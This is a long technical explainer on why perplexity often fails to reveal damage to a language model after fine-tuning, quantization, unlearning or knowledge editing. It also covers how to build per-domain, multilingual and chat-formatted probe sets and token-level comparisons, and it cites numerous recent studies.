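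Someone who updates the same model repeatedly can also keep a record of the most fragile documents. Jin and Ren predicted the damage to the rest of their collection by measuring 30 documents after a new task and comparing the results with those from earlier tasks.

### Language

A probe text in one language may miss damage in another. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya-Expanse-8B facts about 200 invented authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn two of the authors in one language. They repeated the experiment for each language and measured perplexity on 500 web sentences in all ten.

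In four of the ten cases, perplexity rose most in a language other than the one used for unlearning. Unlearning in English or French raised it most in Indonesian, unlearning in Hindi raised it most in Farsi, and unlearning in Korean raised it most in Japanese. The language used for unlearning also affected the average rise across all ten languages, which was 0.55 for English and 1.44 for Farsi. Unlearning in Farsi raised perplexity on Farsi text by 2.57.

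These figures are differences in perplexity rather than ratios, so they can't show which language suffered most relative to its starting point.

Knowing how languages are related doesn't help much in choosing which to test. Grammatical similarity was the best predictor of how far the unlearning itself spread to other languages, but its correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 accounts for only 12 to 16 per cent of the variation. In a second experiment, where the model unlearned national stereotypes, perplexity on Japanese text rose markedly whichever language the researchers used for the unlearning. It is safest to test every language the model's users write in.

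An English-only check can also make unlearning look more complete than it is. After unlearning in English with one method, the model's length-adjusted probability for the correct answers fell from 0.98 in both languages to 0.00 in English and 0.86 in Hindi.

### Familiar and recently learned text

A model can predict two texts equally well and still forget one much faster. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied this in the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B. They fine-tuned it on 52 million tokens of chemistry text, then measured the change in loss on the replies in 50,000 examples from its instruction-tuning data.

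The loss rose less on examples that the base model had predicted well before its instruction training. These examples might also have been easier for the instruction-trained model, so the researchers compared examples on which that model had about the same loss. Those the base model had predicted well still showed only about a quarter as much forgetting as the others. The same trend appeared within individual sources in the instruction data, so it wasn't just due to differences between sources, such as mathematics and casual conversation.

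Perplexity on very familiar text may therefore understate the harm to newer skills. If the fourfold difference carried over to a developer's own model, a rise of 0.01 nats on well-known material could accompany a rise of 0.04 on material the model learned only in its last stage of training. Su and colleagues chose Wikipedia text partly because the models already predicted it well, so their ratios may also be too low for less familiar facts.

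Text that the model never learned to predict is no better as a probe. Material that it learned well but late, such as held-out examples from its instruction training, is more useful.

Perplexity measured before an update doesn't show which material a model is likely to forget. Feng and colleagues pretrained some 135-million-parameter models with music text in the mix and others without it, then trained all of them on music text until they stopped improving. At that point, the models had almost the same loss on music. After further training on chemistry, the models that had seen music text in pretraining had forgotten less of it.

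### Text that helped to shape the update

A probe text that overlaps with the training data can make an update look harmless. Compression can introduce the same bias even without training in the usual sense, because many compression methods run a small calibration text through the model to decide how to round the weights or which ones to delete. These methods best preserve the model's behaviour on text similar to the calibration text.

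In *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) compressed two models with four methods, calibrating on either WikiText or questions about common sense, mathematics or code. Their perplexity test also included WikiText. In all eight combinations of model and method, calibrating on WikiText gave the lowest perplexity but never the best score for common sense, mathematics or code.

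These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Calibration text | Perplexity: GPTQ | Perplexity: AWQ | Mathematics: GPTQ | Mathematics: AWQ | Code: GPTQ | Code: AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 17.22 | 17.36 | 35.85 | 47.34 | 34.03 | 62.10 |
| Mathematics questions | 20.14 | 19.25 | 42.36 | 54.42 | 32.41 | 57.21 |
| Code questions | 19.58 | 18.95 | 32.61 | 43.85 | 42.85 | 68.73 |

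GPTQ has slightly lower perplexity than AWQ when WikiText is the calibration text, even though its code score is 28 points lower. AWQ has the lower perplexity with either of the other two texts. Overlap between the calibration text and the probe text was enough to reverse the ranking.

Something similar may have happened in the financial study, where Ye and colleagues also calibrated on WikiText and GPTQ again had lower perplexity than AWQ. The task scores have the same weakness, because calibrating on mathematics questions probably inflates the mathematics score too. The table therefore can't show which calibration text is best overall.

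Removing exact duplicates from the probe text is necessary but not enough, because different articles from the same collection share a style, a layout and many stock phrases. The replay experiments described earlier had the same problem, and loss on the replayed kinds of text improved more than task scores did. At least part of the probe set should come from sources that were not used in the update, even as calibration or replay data.

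### Where the text is cut

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a scoring program has to divide long documents. The simplest way is to cut them into separate chunks and score each one without the text before it. Hugging Face's *Guide* gives the example of a model that can take six words at a time, scoring a sentence about a startup based in New York City. The second chunk begins at "in", which the model must predict without any context, although the preceding words would have made it easy to predict.

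A sliding window avoids this by overlapping the pieces. Suppose that the window holds 2,048 tokens and moves forward 512 at a time:

1. The program scores all the tokens in the first window.
2. It moves forward by 512 tokens, so that the new window contains 1,536 old tokens and 512 new ones.
3. The model processes the whole window, but the program counts only the loss on the 512 new tokens.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the text ends.

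After the first window, every token has between 1,536 and 2,047 tokens of context. This takes about four times as much computation, because the model processes most tokens four times.

Duan (2026) used both procedures on Gemma-2-2B in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, a study mainly of changes inside the model. The separate chunks were 256 tokens long, and the sliding window had the sizes just described.

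| Weights | Perplexity, separate chunks | Change | Perplexity, sliding window | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 458.5 | – | 46.4 | – |
| 8-bit | 470.6 | +2.62% | 46.8 | +0.82% |
| 7-bit | 432.6 | −5.65% | 43.4 | −6.49% |
| 6-bit | 476.8 | +3.99% | 44.8 | −3.45% |

The 6-bit model was 3.99 per cent worse by one procedure and 3.45 per cent better by the other. With a limit of 2 per cent, a developer would have rejected the model under the first procedure and accepted it under the second. Perplexity with separate chunks rose by between 3.4 and 4.8 per cent on each of five random samples, so an unlucky sample does not explain the difference.

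It is less certain that the amount of context caused the reversal, because the two runs also used different software and both starting perplexities are strangely high. Ye and colleagues got 7.22 for Llama-3.1-8B on WikiText, and a smaller model alone shouldn't explain a perplexity of 46, let alone 458. One possible cause is a missing start-of-text marker. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs*, by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, lists this marker first among the things developers must get right, because Gemma's loss changes without it. A model that predicts this badly before compression is also an unreliable baseline, and rounding its weights might improve its predictions by accident.

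The practical advice holds despite these doubts. A developer should keep the procedure fixed, confirm that the original model's perplexity is plausible, and be suspicious of any small change in perplexity that reverses sign when the window changes.

The amount of context should also match how people use the model. An update trained only on short questions could make the model worse at using long documents, and perplexity measured on 256-token chunks can't reveal that. The developer can test short and long contexts in one pass over long documents by averaging the loss separately for tokens near the start and for those with at least 1,500 tokens before them.

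### Chat formatting

Instruction-tuned models learn from conversations in which special markers mark the start and end of each turn. Plain text lacks these markers, so it is unusual input for such a model. It is still a useful test of general language ability, but it doesn't measure how well the model predicts good replies in a conversation.

To test that, the developer needs conversations in the model's own chat format and should count only the loss on the replies. The open-source evaluation tool described in Marin's *perplexity gap analysis* can score every byte of a plain text, or only a target reply while the model still sees the prompt. Feng and colleagues counted only the replies.

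Including the other tokens would make the result harder to interpret. The markers are almost perfectly predictable, so they increase the token count but add almost nothing to the total loss. If a reply has 40 tokens whose loss rises by an average of 0.10 nats, and the program also counts 10 markers whose loss doesn't change, the measured rise is only 0.08 nats. Including users' questions can raise the measured loss even when the model's answers are no worse, because an update can make the model worse at predicting what people will ask.

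The probe text's format has to be the same before and after the update, down to spaces and line breaks. If the update introduces a new chat format, loss under the old format may rise only because the model has adapted to the new one. The developer can check this by scoring both models in both formats.

Format can matter even when the subject stays the same. He and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on one set of common-sense questions, presented in several formats. Llama 3 8B scored 63.21 on common-sense tests when the calibration text contained only the questions, and 68.27 when it also contained answers and worked reasoning. The experiment tested calibration rather than probing, but it suggests that questions and reasoned answers exercise different parts of a model, so a probe set for an assistant should include full answers.

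### Building a probe set

No single text can be near the update and far from it, familiar and recently learned, and in every language. The obvious solution is to combine many texts, but combining their scores into one average can hide the damage again. Suppose that a developer scores 1,000 documents of equal length:

| Domain | Documents | Rise in log loss | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 500 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
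| Encyclopedia articles | 200 | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| Program code | 200 | −0.010 | 0.990 |
| Business letters | 60 | −0.005 | 0.995 |
| French | 40 | 0.250 | 1.284 |
| All documents | 1,000 | 0.0095 | 1.010 |

French perplexity has risen by 28 per cent, but pooled perplexity has risen by only 1 per cent. If the changes within each domain have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the pooled rise runs from about 0.003 to 0.016. The update would stay within the budget of 0.020 used in the earlier examples, but the French documents alone would far exceed it, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.28.

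Giving each domain equal weight would catch the problem here, because the average rise would be 0.048. But with twenty domains, nineteen of them unchanged, the same damage to French would give an average rise of only 0.0125, and the model would pass. The developer therefore has to check each domain separately, against its own limit. Mixing sources is not enough on its own. ME-PPL, the probe text for model editing, draws on seven collections but produces a single figure.

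*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) is about training new models with help from existing ones, but it is a good example of testing on a wide range of text. Lu and Liu measured perplexity on unseen text from the training collection and on eleven other collections, covering news, law, medicine, mathematics, code and several languages. The training collection and the others sometimes gave opposite results. With one small helper model, perplexity got 0.3 per cent worse on the training collection but improved by an average of 1.6 per cent on the others. Testing only on the training collection would have suggested that the method did slight harm.

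For a concrete case, imagine an insurer that wants to fine-tune an assistant on its own policy documents. Its probe set could contain these groups:

| Group | Possible material | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Near the update | Other insurers' policies and claims letters | Shows damage to closely related knowledge |
| Far from the update | Code, mathematics, medicine, news and fiction, each reported separately | Shows damage that similarity wouldn't predict |
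| Other languages | Ordinary text in every language that customers use | Damage may be worst in an unexpected language |
| Recently learned | Held-out examples from the model's instruction training | Newer skills may be the first to go |
| Actual use | Customers' questions with good replies, in the chat format | Tests the work that the assistant will do |
| Known weak spots | Documents that suffered most in earlier updates | Gives an early warning |

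Perplexity on the last group will overstate the average damage, because the insurer chose those documents for their fragility. That group needs a looser limit, or none if the insurer only treats a rise as a reason to look more closely. Perplexity on the first group may well fall, since the new training covers similar material. That fall is welcome, but it shouldn't offset a rise in another group. If the insurer were making the model unlearn something instead, it would also report perplexity on the removed material separately.

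The replies in an assistant's old conversations came from the earlier model, so that model predicts them easily. Almost any change to the weights, even an improvement, would then raise perplexity and look like damage. Replies that staff wrote make a fairer test. The insurer also needs permission to use customers' messages and should remove personal details before storing a permanent copy.

Ye and colleagues recommend that a financial company compare the original and compressed models on representative examples and report scores on classification and numerical questions separately. Their advice is about task scores, and a few task tests are worth adding to any probe set. Their study does not show that perplexity on better-chosen text would have ranked GPTQ correctly.

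Each group needs enough documents to support its own decision. With a standard deviation of 0.10 nats, about 100 documents give a 95 per cent interval of 0.020 nats either side of the average, and about 400 narrow it to 0.010. Checking many domains also produces more false alarms, so the correction for repeated checks applies here too. The checks still take little time. Eight domains with 400 documents of 500 tokens each come to 1.6 million tokens, which a 4-billion-parameter model can process in under six minutes at the 5,000 tokens a second that *zip2zip* reports.

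## Why average perplexity can stay still while predictions change

Splitting a probe text into groups makes damage easier to see, but each group's result is still an average, which can stay steady while the individual predictions change a lot.

### Gains that offset losses

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities. For a text of two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, it is

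1 / √(0.4 × 0.2) = 3.54

If an update halves the first token's probability and doubles the second's, the product of the two stays the same, and so does the perplexity. But the loss rises by 0.69 nats on the first token and falls by the same amount on the second.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) made this point about compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They quantized Llama2-13b in four ways and plotted how each token's log-probability changed on WikiText. The changes fell roughly evenly on either side of zero, as if quantization had added random noise. They argued that symmetric noise averages out, so perplexity would stay the same however strong the noise became. They tested this by adding noise to the log-probabilities of the model's chat version. The first four columns of the table below are theirs.

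| Standard deviation of noise | Reported perplexity | Correct token ranked first | KL divergence | Perplexity implied by KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 61.3% | 0 | 5.70 |
| 1 | 5.70 | 58.2% | 0.20 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 42.5% | 1.86 | 37 |
| 5 | 5.70 | 21.5% | 5.67 | 1,650 |

The constant perplexity of 5.70 is misleading because it could occur only if the researchers didn't rescale the probabilities after adding noise. A real model's probabilities always add up to 1, but the altered ones don't until they are rescaled. Suppose that two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and noise adds 1 to one log-probability and subtracts 1 from the other. The new values are 1.36 and 0.18, which rescale to 0.88 and 0.12. If both tokens are equally likely to be correct, the average loss rises from 0.69 to 1.13 nats.

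In general, noise that is independent of which token is correct raises the expected loss by exactly the expected KL divergence. The last column applies that rule, assuming the KL figures come from the same text. Even the mildest noise in the test would have raised perplexity by 22 per cent, which is above any sensible limit.

The argument works much better for weak noise, because the rise in loss is at most half the square of the noise's standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical token's probability changes by about 10 per cent, but perplexity rises by no more than 0.5 per cent. llama.cpp's developers measured a rise of about that size for a 6-bit copy of Llama 3 8B. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how accurately noise represents compression.

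Large changes can cancel out only if some of them are real improvements. If the earlier model's probabilities were perfect, any change would raise the expected loss. Real models have plenty of room to improve, so gains from fine-tuning can easily offset worse predictions elsewhere.

Perplexity can also miss a change without any cancellation, because it uses only the probability of the correct token, not its rank among the other tokens. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.501 at every position and another token has 0.499. If an update swaps these probabilities, the model's top prediction changes from right to wrong at every position, but perplexity rises only from 1.996 to 2.004.

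Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent Token Metrics*, prove that for any text, and any difference in perplexity however small, there are two sets of model outputs within that difference whose most likely tokens disagree at every position. The proof doesn't show how common such disagreement is. They also give some evidence from Llama 2 models, which they pruned by removing either the smallest weights or random ones. Perplexity was no better than guessing at telling the two kinds of pruning apart, but the position of the first changed token did distinguish them.

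### Damage to a few tokens

Suppose that an update makes 1 per cent of the tokens in a text much harder to predict, adding 2 nats to the loss on each, and leaves the rest alone. The probabilities of the affected tokens fall to about a seventh of what they were. The average loss rises by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 nats, and the perplexity ratio is

e^0.02 = 1.02

If the affected tokens are names, dates or rare technical words, the model may have become useless for some purposes. Yet the change would be only just large enough to detect with a budget of 0.020 nats.

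Research on reinforcement learning shows that a lot can depend on a small share of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after two versions of this training, which rewards the model for correct answers instead of having it imitate examples. In the trained models' own answers to competition mathematics problems, the predictions were almost unchanged at more than 83 per cent of positions with one version and more than 98 per cent with the other.

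The team then let the second of these models write answers, but had the original model choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. This replaced about 5 per cent of the tokens, or 29 in an average answer. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 25.5 per cent to below 8.3 per cent, roughly the original model's level. Most of the replacements looked reasonable to a human reader.

That experiment reversed an improvement, but a harmful update could be just as concentrated. Perplexity on a fixed text also doesn't measure how one different token can change the rest of an answer when the model writes freely. In the same study, supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, spread its changes over many more positions, so dilution is probably less of a problem there.

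### Tokens that depend on distant text

Dilution has been studied most in long documents. Most tokens in a report can be predicted from the last few sentences, and only a few depend on something many pages earlier, such as a name or a figure. A model could lose the ability to use text from that far back and still predict nearly all the other tokens.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, looked for those few tokens in US government reports. They had a strong model score each token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only the nearest 4,096 tokens. They kept a token if:

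- the full text raised its log-probability by more than 2 nats, which shows that it depends on distant text; and
- its probability with the full text was above e⁻² (about 0.14), which removes tokens that are hard to predict in any case.

They call perplexity on the remaining tokens LongPPL. To test whether it was more informative than ordinary perplexity, they measured both on various models and compared the results with the models' scores on three sets of long-text tasks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a good measure should have a correlation near −1.

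| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, applied the same two conditions to 10,000 government reports, using Llama-3.1-8B to select the tokens. Only 1.42 per cent of about 328 million tokens met both. If the loss rose by exactly 2 nats on each of those tokens and stayed the same on the rest, the average loss would rise by 0.028 nats and perplexity by 2.9 per cent.

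The real rise could be larger, because 2 nats is the minimum for a selected token and other tokens may also become slightly harder to predict. But in the same reports, Llama-3.1-8B predicted at least 25 per cent of the tokens better with the distant text removed. A model that stopped using distant text might therefore improve on a quarter of the tokens, which would offset part of the damage.

These correlations come from comparing different models, whereas a damage check compares one model before and after a change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a closer case, in which researchers adapted one base model, LLaMA2-7B, to longer texts by several methods. Among those versions, ordinary perplexity on government reports did track performance on long-text tasks. Because the versions share a starting point, they probably differ mainly in how well they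 handle long text, which leaves less unrelated variation to obscure the correlation. That is encouraging for before-and-after checks, but all these updates were meant to change how the model uses long text. An update with another purpose could improve average perplexity through unrelated gains that hide a loss in long-text ability.

A developer who cares about long documents can measure loss on selected tokens alongside ordinary perplexity. One model should make the selection, which should then stay fixed so that both versions are scored on the same tokens. Results can be unreliable for documents with few selected tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out documents with fewer than ten because their LongPPL was sometimes extremely large. In Qiao and colleagues' collection, the number of selected tokens per document ranged from 6 to 7,127.

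LongPPL isn't a better measure for every purpose either. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used it to compare reasoning strategies on short passages of worked reasoning. LongPPL's rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.62 under two different settings, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. Leaving out most tokens makes sense only when there is good reason to think they don't matter.

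### Confidence and accuracy

Perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, separate the two with a simple model of a task that has two possible answers. Suppose that the model picks the right answer in a share a of cases, and always gives its pick the probability c. When the pick is right, the correct answer had probability c and the loss is −ln c. When it is wrong, the correct answer had only 1 − c. The average is

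log loss = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

With 85 per cent accuracy and 99 per cent confidence, this gives

0.85 × 0.010 + 0.15 × 4.605 = 0.70

Nearly all of that loss comes from the wrong answers. A model that always gave both options a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, which is slightly better than this model's, even though this model is right 85 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Log loss | Perplexity |
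|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 99% | 0.70 | 2.01 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.42 | 1.53 |

An update that moves a model from the first row to the second makes it less accurate but lowers its perplexity by 18 per cent. A developer watching for a rise in perplexity would accept the update and might mistake it for an improvement.

Perplexity can also give a false alarm by rising when accuracy has not fallen. If the model goes from the third row to the first, perplexity rises by 32 per cent although no answer changes. Going from the second row to the first raises it by 22 per cent even though accuracy improves. To reach 99 per cent confidence without any rise in perplexity, the model in the second row would need an accuracy of 89.3 per cent.

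For a given accuracy, the loss is lowest when the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence equals its accuracy, as in the last two rows. If the earlier model is well calibrated on this task, a fall in accuracy always raises perplexity, because no change in confidence can fully make up for it. Accuracy can therefore fall without raising perplexity only if the earlier model's confidence was already wrong.

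*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports that large models are often well calibrated after a single pass through their pretraining data but tend to lose that calibration in fine-tuning. The false alarm is therefore the more likely error when a developer fine-tunes a base model. The hidden loss is more of a risk when the earlier model has already been fine-tuned, as chat models have.

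Berta and colleagues split the loss into calibration error, which can be removed by adjusting the probabilities afterwards, and refinement error, which remains. The usual adjustment is temperature scaling, which multiplies all the log-probabilities by one number, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out data, and then rescales the resulting probabilities so that they add up to 1. The order of the candidates doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. In the two-answer example, multiplying by 0.38 turns 99 per cent confidence into 85 per cent. The model in the first row then has a loss of 0.42 and correctly ranks above the model in the second row.

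A developer can do the same in a damage check by fitting one temperature for each version of the model on some of the probe documents, then comparing losses on the rest. If most of a rise in loss disappears, the update has mainly changed the model's confidence. That may still matter to users, since a model that samples words from its predicted probabilities will write differently when its confidence changes, but resetting the temperature is much easier than repeating the training.

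Such adjustments can affect which checkpoint looks best. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) reports results from fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions. After weight averaging and temperature scaling, the first and second epochs swapped ranks on perplexity, and the second and third swapped ranks on MMLU accuracy. The MMLU change must come from the averaging, because temperature scaling can't change which answer has the highest probability.

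Real models don't have the same confidence on every question, so Veličković and colleagues also tracked a small model as it learned to classify strings of up to 16 bits by whether they contained an odd or even number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, perplexity and a score for correct answers had a correlation of −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, meaning that checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to score better. The checkpoint with the best score on these longer strings was among the worst by perplexity and among the most confident.

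Perplexity was therefore most misleading on material unlike anything in training. A probe text of ordinary prose resembles the first test more than the second. Developers have more reason to be cautious with probe texts in a format or length that was rare in the earlier model's training data.

### A proof about copying

The same paper proves that a model can make an error while its average loss stays close to zero. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose that a model can copy some string correctly however long it gets, such as a row of zeros. Then, at every sufficiently great length, there is another string that the model copies wrongly, with log-perplexity as close as you like to that of the correctly copied string. If the model is completely certain about the first string, log-perplexity on the miscopied strings tends to zero as the length grows.

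The proof changes a single bit of the string. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues showed that, in the kind of model the proof covers, changing one symbol in a very long input barely affects the output probabilities. The model therefore writes out the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. The loss on that bit may be large, but the average divides it by the length of the string. For instance, if the model gave the correct bit a probability of one in a billion, the loss would be 20.7 nats, which adds only 0.002 nats to the average over 10,000 bits.

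The theorem has several conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, and represents word order in one of the usual ways.
- It always writes the most probable bit.
- Its probability for the correct bit in the first string stays above one half by a fixed margin at every length.
- No probability falls below some tiny minimum, so the loss on one bit can't be infinite.

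Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google. They compared strings of zeros with strings of zeros that ended in a 1. As the strings grew longer, each model's probabilities for the two inputs became more alike, as did the two log-perplexities, and the chance of writing the final 1 fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the string too soon.

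The theorem is of little use for judging how well perplexity monitoring works on ordinary text. It compares one model's performance on two inputs, whereas a damage check compares two models on the same input. The error it predicts comes from the model's design, so the earlier model would normally make it too, and it wouldn't count as damage from an update. The theorem also doesn't establish how often such strings occur, and prose contains few passages whose meaning depends on one symbol among thousands.

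Changes in predictions that average perplexity misses matter more in exact work, such as copying account numbers or configuration files, where one wrong character can spoil the result. Low perplexity on such material does not show that every character is right. The developer should have the original and changed models write the output, then check each output character by character.

### Comparing the losses token by token

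Most of these effects are easier to see if the developer saves the loss on every token instead of a total for each document. For 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each, the per-token losses take up about 2 megabytes per model.

Averaging the absolute changes in the tokens' log probabilities reveals cancellation. In the example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, the average change is zero, but the average absolute change is 0.69 nats. Harmless updates also change individual tokens' probabilities, so this figure needs a baseline, such as the harmless repeat runs used earlier to set a limit.

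Damage that is diluted in the average shows up in the tokens whose loss rose most. But some tokens will have the largest rises even when the changes are pure noise, so an average over the worst 1 per cent will always look alarming. It is safer to choose groups of tokens in advance (numbers, names, tokens that depend on distant text) and measure the rise in loss for each group. Alternatively, the developer can look for a pattern in half of the documents and test it on the other half.

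A change in confidence can look like concentrated damage. When the model in the two-answer example goes from 85 to 99 per cent confidence, the loss falls by 0.15 nats on 85 per cent of the answers and rises by 2.7 nats on the rest. The model's answers are all the same as before, but a list of the worst tokens would make it look as if the model had lost something. Temperature scaling and checking whether the model's first choice has changed both help to distinguish a change in confidence from concentrated damage.

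Losses on the correct tokens can't show a change among the other candidates. Detecting such a change requires the model's top choices or its full probabilities, which measures such as flips and KL divergence use. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest a method that needs only losses. The earlier model generates a continuation, using its most probable token at each step, and the updated model's loss is measured on that text. Wherever the updated model ranks a different token first, it gives the earlier model's token a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least 0.69 nats. If the average loss over 100 tokens is 0.1, the two models' top choices can differ on at most 14 of them.

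If the changed model has a high loss on a continuation written by the earlier model, that doesn't prove the two models disagree, because even an unchanged model has a high loss on its own text when it was unsure what to write. The developer needs to compare the loss with the earlier model's loss on the same continuation. If the changed model's loss is higher, its predictions have changed, but not necessarily for the worse.

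## Lost knowledge and judgement that perplexity misses or misranks

In principle, perplexity could miss real harm when gains offset losses or when damage is confined to a few tokens. Several studies from 2026 measured perplexity alongside a particular ability, and changes in perplexity often didn't match changes in the ability. In some cases the ability declined while perplexity hardly moved. More often perplexity did rise, but the size of the rise was a poor guide to what the model had lost.

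### Deciding which documents to believe

Many assistants use a search program that finds a few documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. If a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model must rely on one or the other. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) tested whether editing some facts changes how a model makes this choice for other facts.

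Anand edited 1,000 CounterFact facts into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a different method in each run, then tested the model on 174 facts about other subjects. The unedited model had answered all of these correctly and confidently under three different wordings. For each fact, Anand wrote four short passages. One agreed with the answer the model remembered. The others all gave the same different answer, presented as a genuine update, as a plain false statement, or as a false statement with an unsupported appeal to authority. The score for each passage is

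margin = ln p(different answer) − ln p(remembered answer)

A positive margin means the model favors the different answer. The question, passage and both answers stay the same before and after editing, so any change in the margin comes from the edits.

The average margin was a bad summary because the margins rose for some facts and fell for others. The spread changed more clearly. In a pilot run with LoRA, the standard deviation of the margins fell from 12.08 to 5.56, so the margins differed less from fact to fact.

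A narrower spread isn't harmful in itself, because an edit that halved every margin would leave the model's choices and their order of confidence unchanged. Anand's main measure therefore tests whether a system could still use the margins to decide when not to answer. It ranks the decisions from the largest margin (in either direction) to the smallest, then plots the error rate as the system answers more of them. The area under this curve is roughly the average of those error rates.

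Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong. We calculate its error rate on the decision it was most confident about, then on the top two, the top three and all four. If the model was least confident about the wrong decision, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.06. If it was most confident about the wrong decision, they are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which average 0.52. Accuracy is 75 per cent in both cases, but the model's confidence helps identify the mistake only in the first.

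These are the results after 1,000 edits, along with the results for two models that Anand damaged with random noise instead. The spread is for the plain false statements.

| Model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of margins (unedited = 1) | Increase in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Noise the size of an edit | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
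| Strongest noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | not given | 0.088 |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |
| LoRA, aggressive settings | 0.6100 | 39.23 | 0.46 | 0.124 |

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but affected the area about twenty times as much as noise the size of an edit did. If a system had answered only when the model was most confident, in a quarter of decisions, its error rate would have risen from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent.

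The MMLU test could easily have missed a real difference of two or three points between the two models, even though their scores were identical, because the sample was probably small. All the scores are multiples of 0.0025, which suggests 400 questions. Both models would then have got 251 right, though not necessarily the same 251.

Gentle LoRA and MEMIT did nearly equal harm but pushed the model in opposite directions. Gentle LoRA made it more likely to keep its own answers, while MEMIT made it more likely to follow the passages. Both edited models became worse at distinguishing when to keep their own answer from when to follow the passage.

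The noise experiments are the best evidence that MEMIT didn't harm judgement just by making the model worse overall. Anand added noise at five strengths. The strongest cut MMLU to 0.3725 but harmed judgement less than MEMIT did, even though MEMIT lowered MMLU by only about two points.

In another control, Anand repeated the aggressive LoRA edits but trained each one towards an answer that belonged to a different fact. After 100 edits, this narrowed the spread of margins about as much as the real edits did, so Anand treats the effect of aggressive LoRA as an artefact of fine-tuning in general. The list of tested models includes no such control for gentle LoRA, and the same explanation may apply there. The harm matters just as much to a developer whatever its cause, but it would be a mistake to blame it on the edited facts.

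MEMIT changed five weight matrices in this model, and the effect on the spread came from the changes in combination. Applying any one of them alone had almost no effect, but removing any one from the full set undid about half of it. Inspecting the edited model one layer at a time would therefore have missed the problem.

### What perplexity could tell a developer about the edits

Perplexity did rise after these edits, by a factor of 1.17 for MEMIT, 2.96 for gentle LoRA and 4.00 for aggressive LoRA. All three would have been rejected under a budget of 0.020 nats.

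The size of the rise was a poor measure of the harm, though. MEMIT raised the average log loss by 0.16 nats and gentle LoRA raised it by 1.08, but they damaged the model's judgement almost equally. The strongest noise raised log loss by 0.97 nats but did less damage than MEMIT. A developer who chose MEMIT over gentle LoRA for its lower perplexity would have gained nothing in judgement.

Part of the difference between MEMIT and LoRA may have little to do with lost knowledge. With gentle LoRA, perplexity reached 22.07 after the first 100 edits, so the first tenth of the edits accounted for three quarters of the total rise in log loss. That would make sense if the model was mostly adapting to the short, uniform sentences it was trained on.

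Perplexity does correctly rank by harm the three methods that left MMLU roughly intact, but the gap in harm between MEMIT and gentle LoRA is tiny. When Anand applied the same 1,000 edits with MEMIT in a different order, the increase in area was 0.107 instead of 0.102, which is enough to close the gap.

Perplexity was no better at identifying what kind of damage had occurred. AlphaEdit and gentle LoRA ended with similar perplexities, 30.70 and 28.96. One model was guessing on MMLU and the other had lost nothing that MMLU could detect. (Since the AlphaEdit model had collapsed, its score for judgement doesn't mean much.)

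The order of the edits mattered enormously for AlphaEdit:

| Order of the same 1,000 edits | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30.70 | 0.2750 |
| Second | 1,766.24 | 0.2450 |
| Third | 15.31 | 0.5175 |

Within this one method, higher perplexity went with lower scores, but Yang and colleagues' threshold of 1,000 would have caught only one of the two collapsed models. A developer who had tried only the third order might have concluded that AlphaEdit was fairly safe at this scale.

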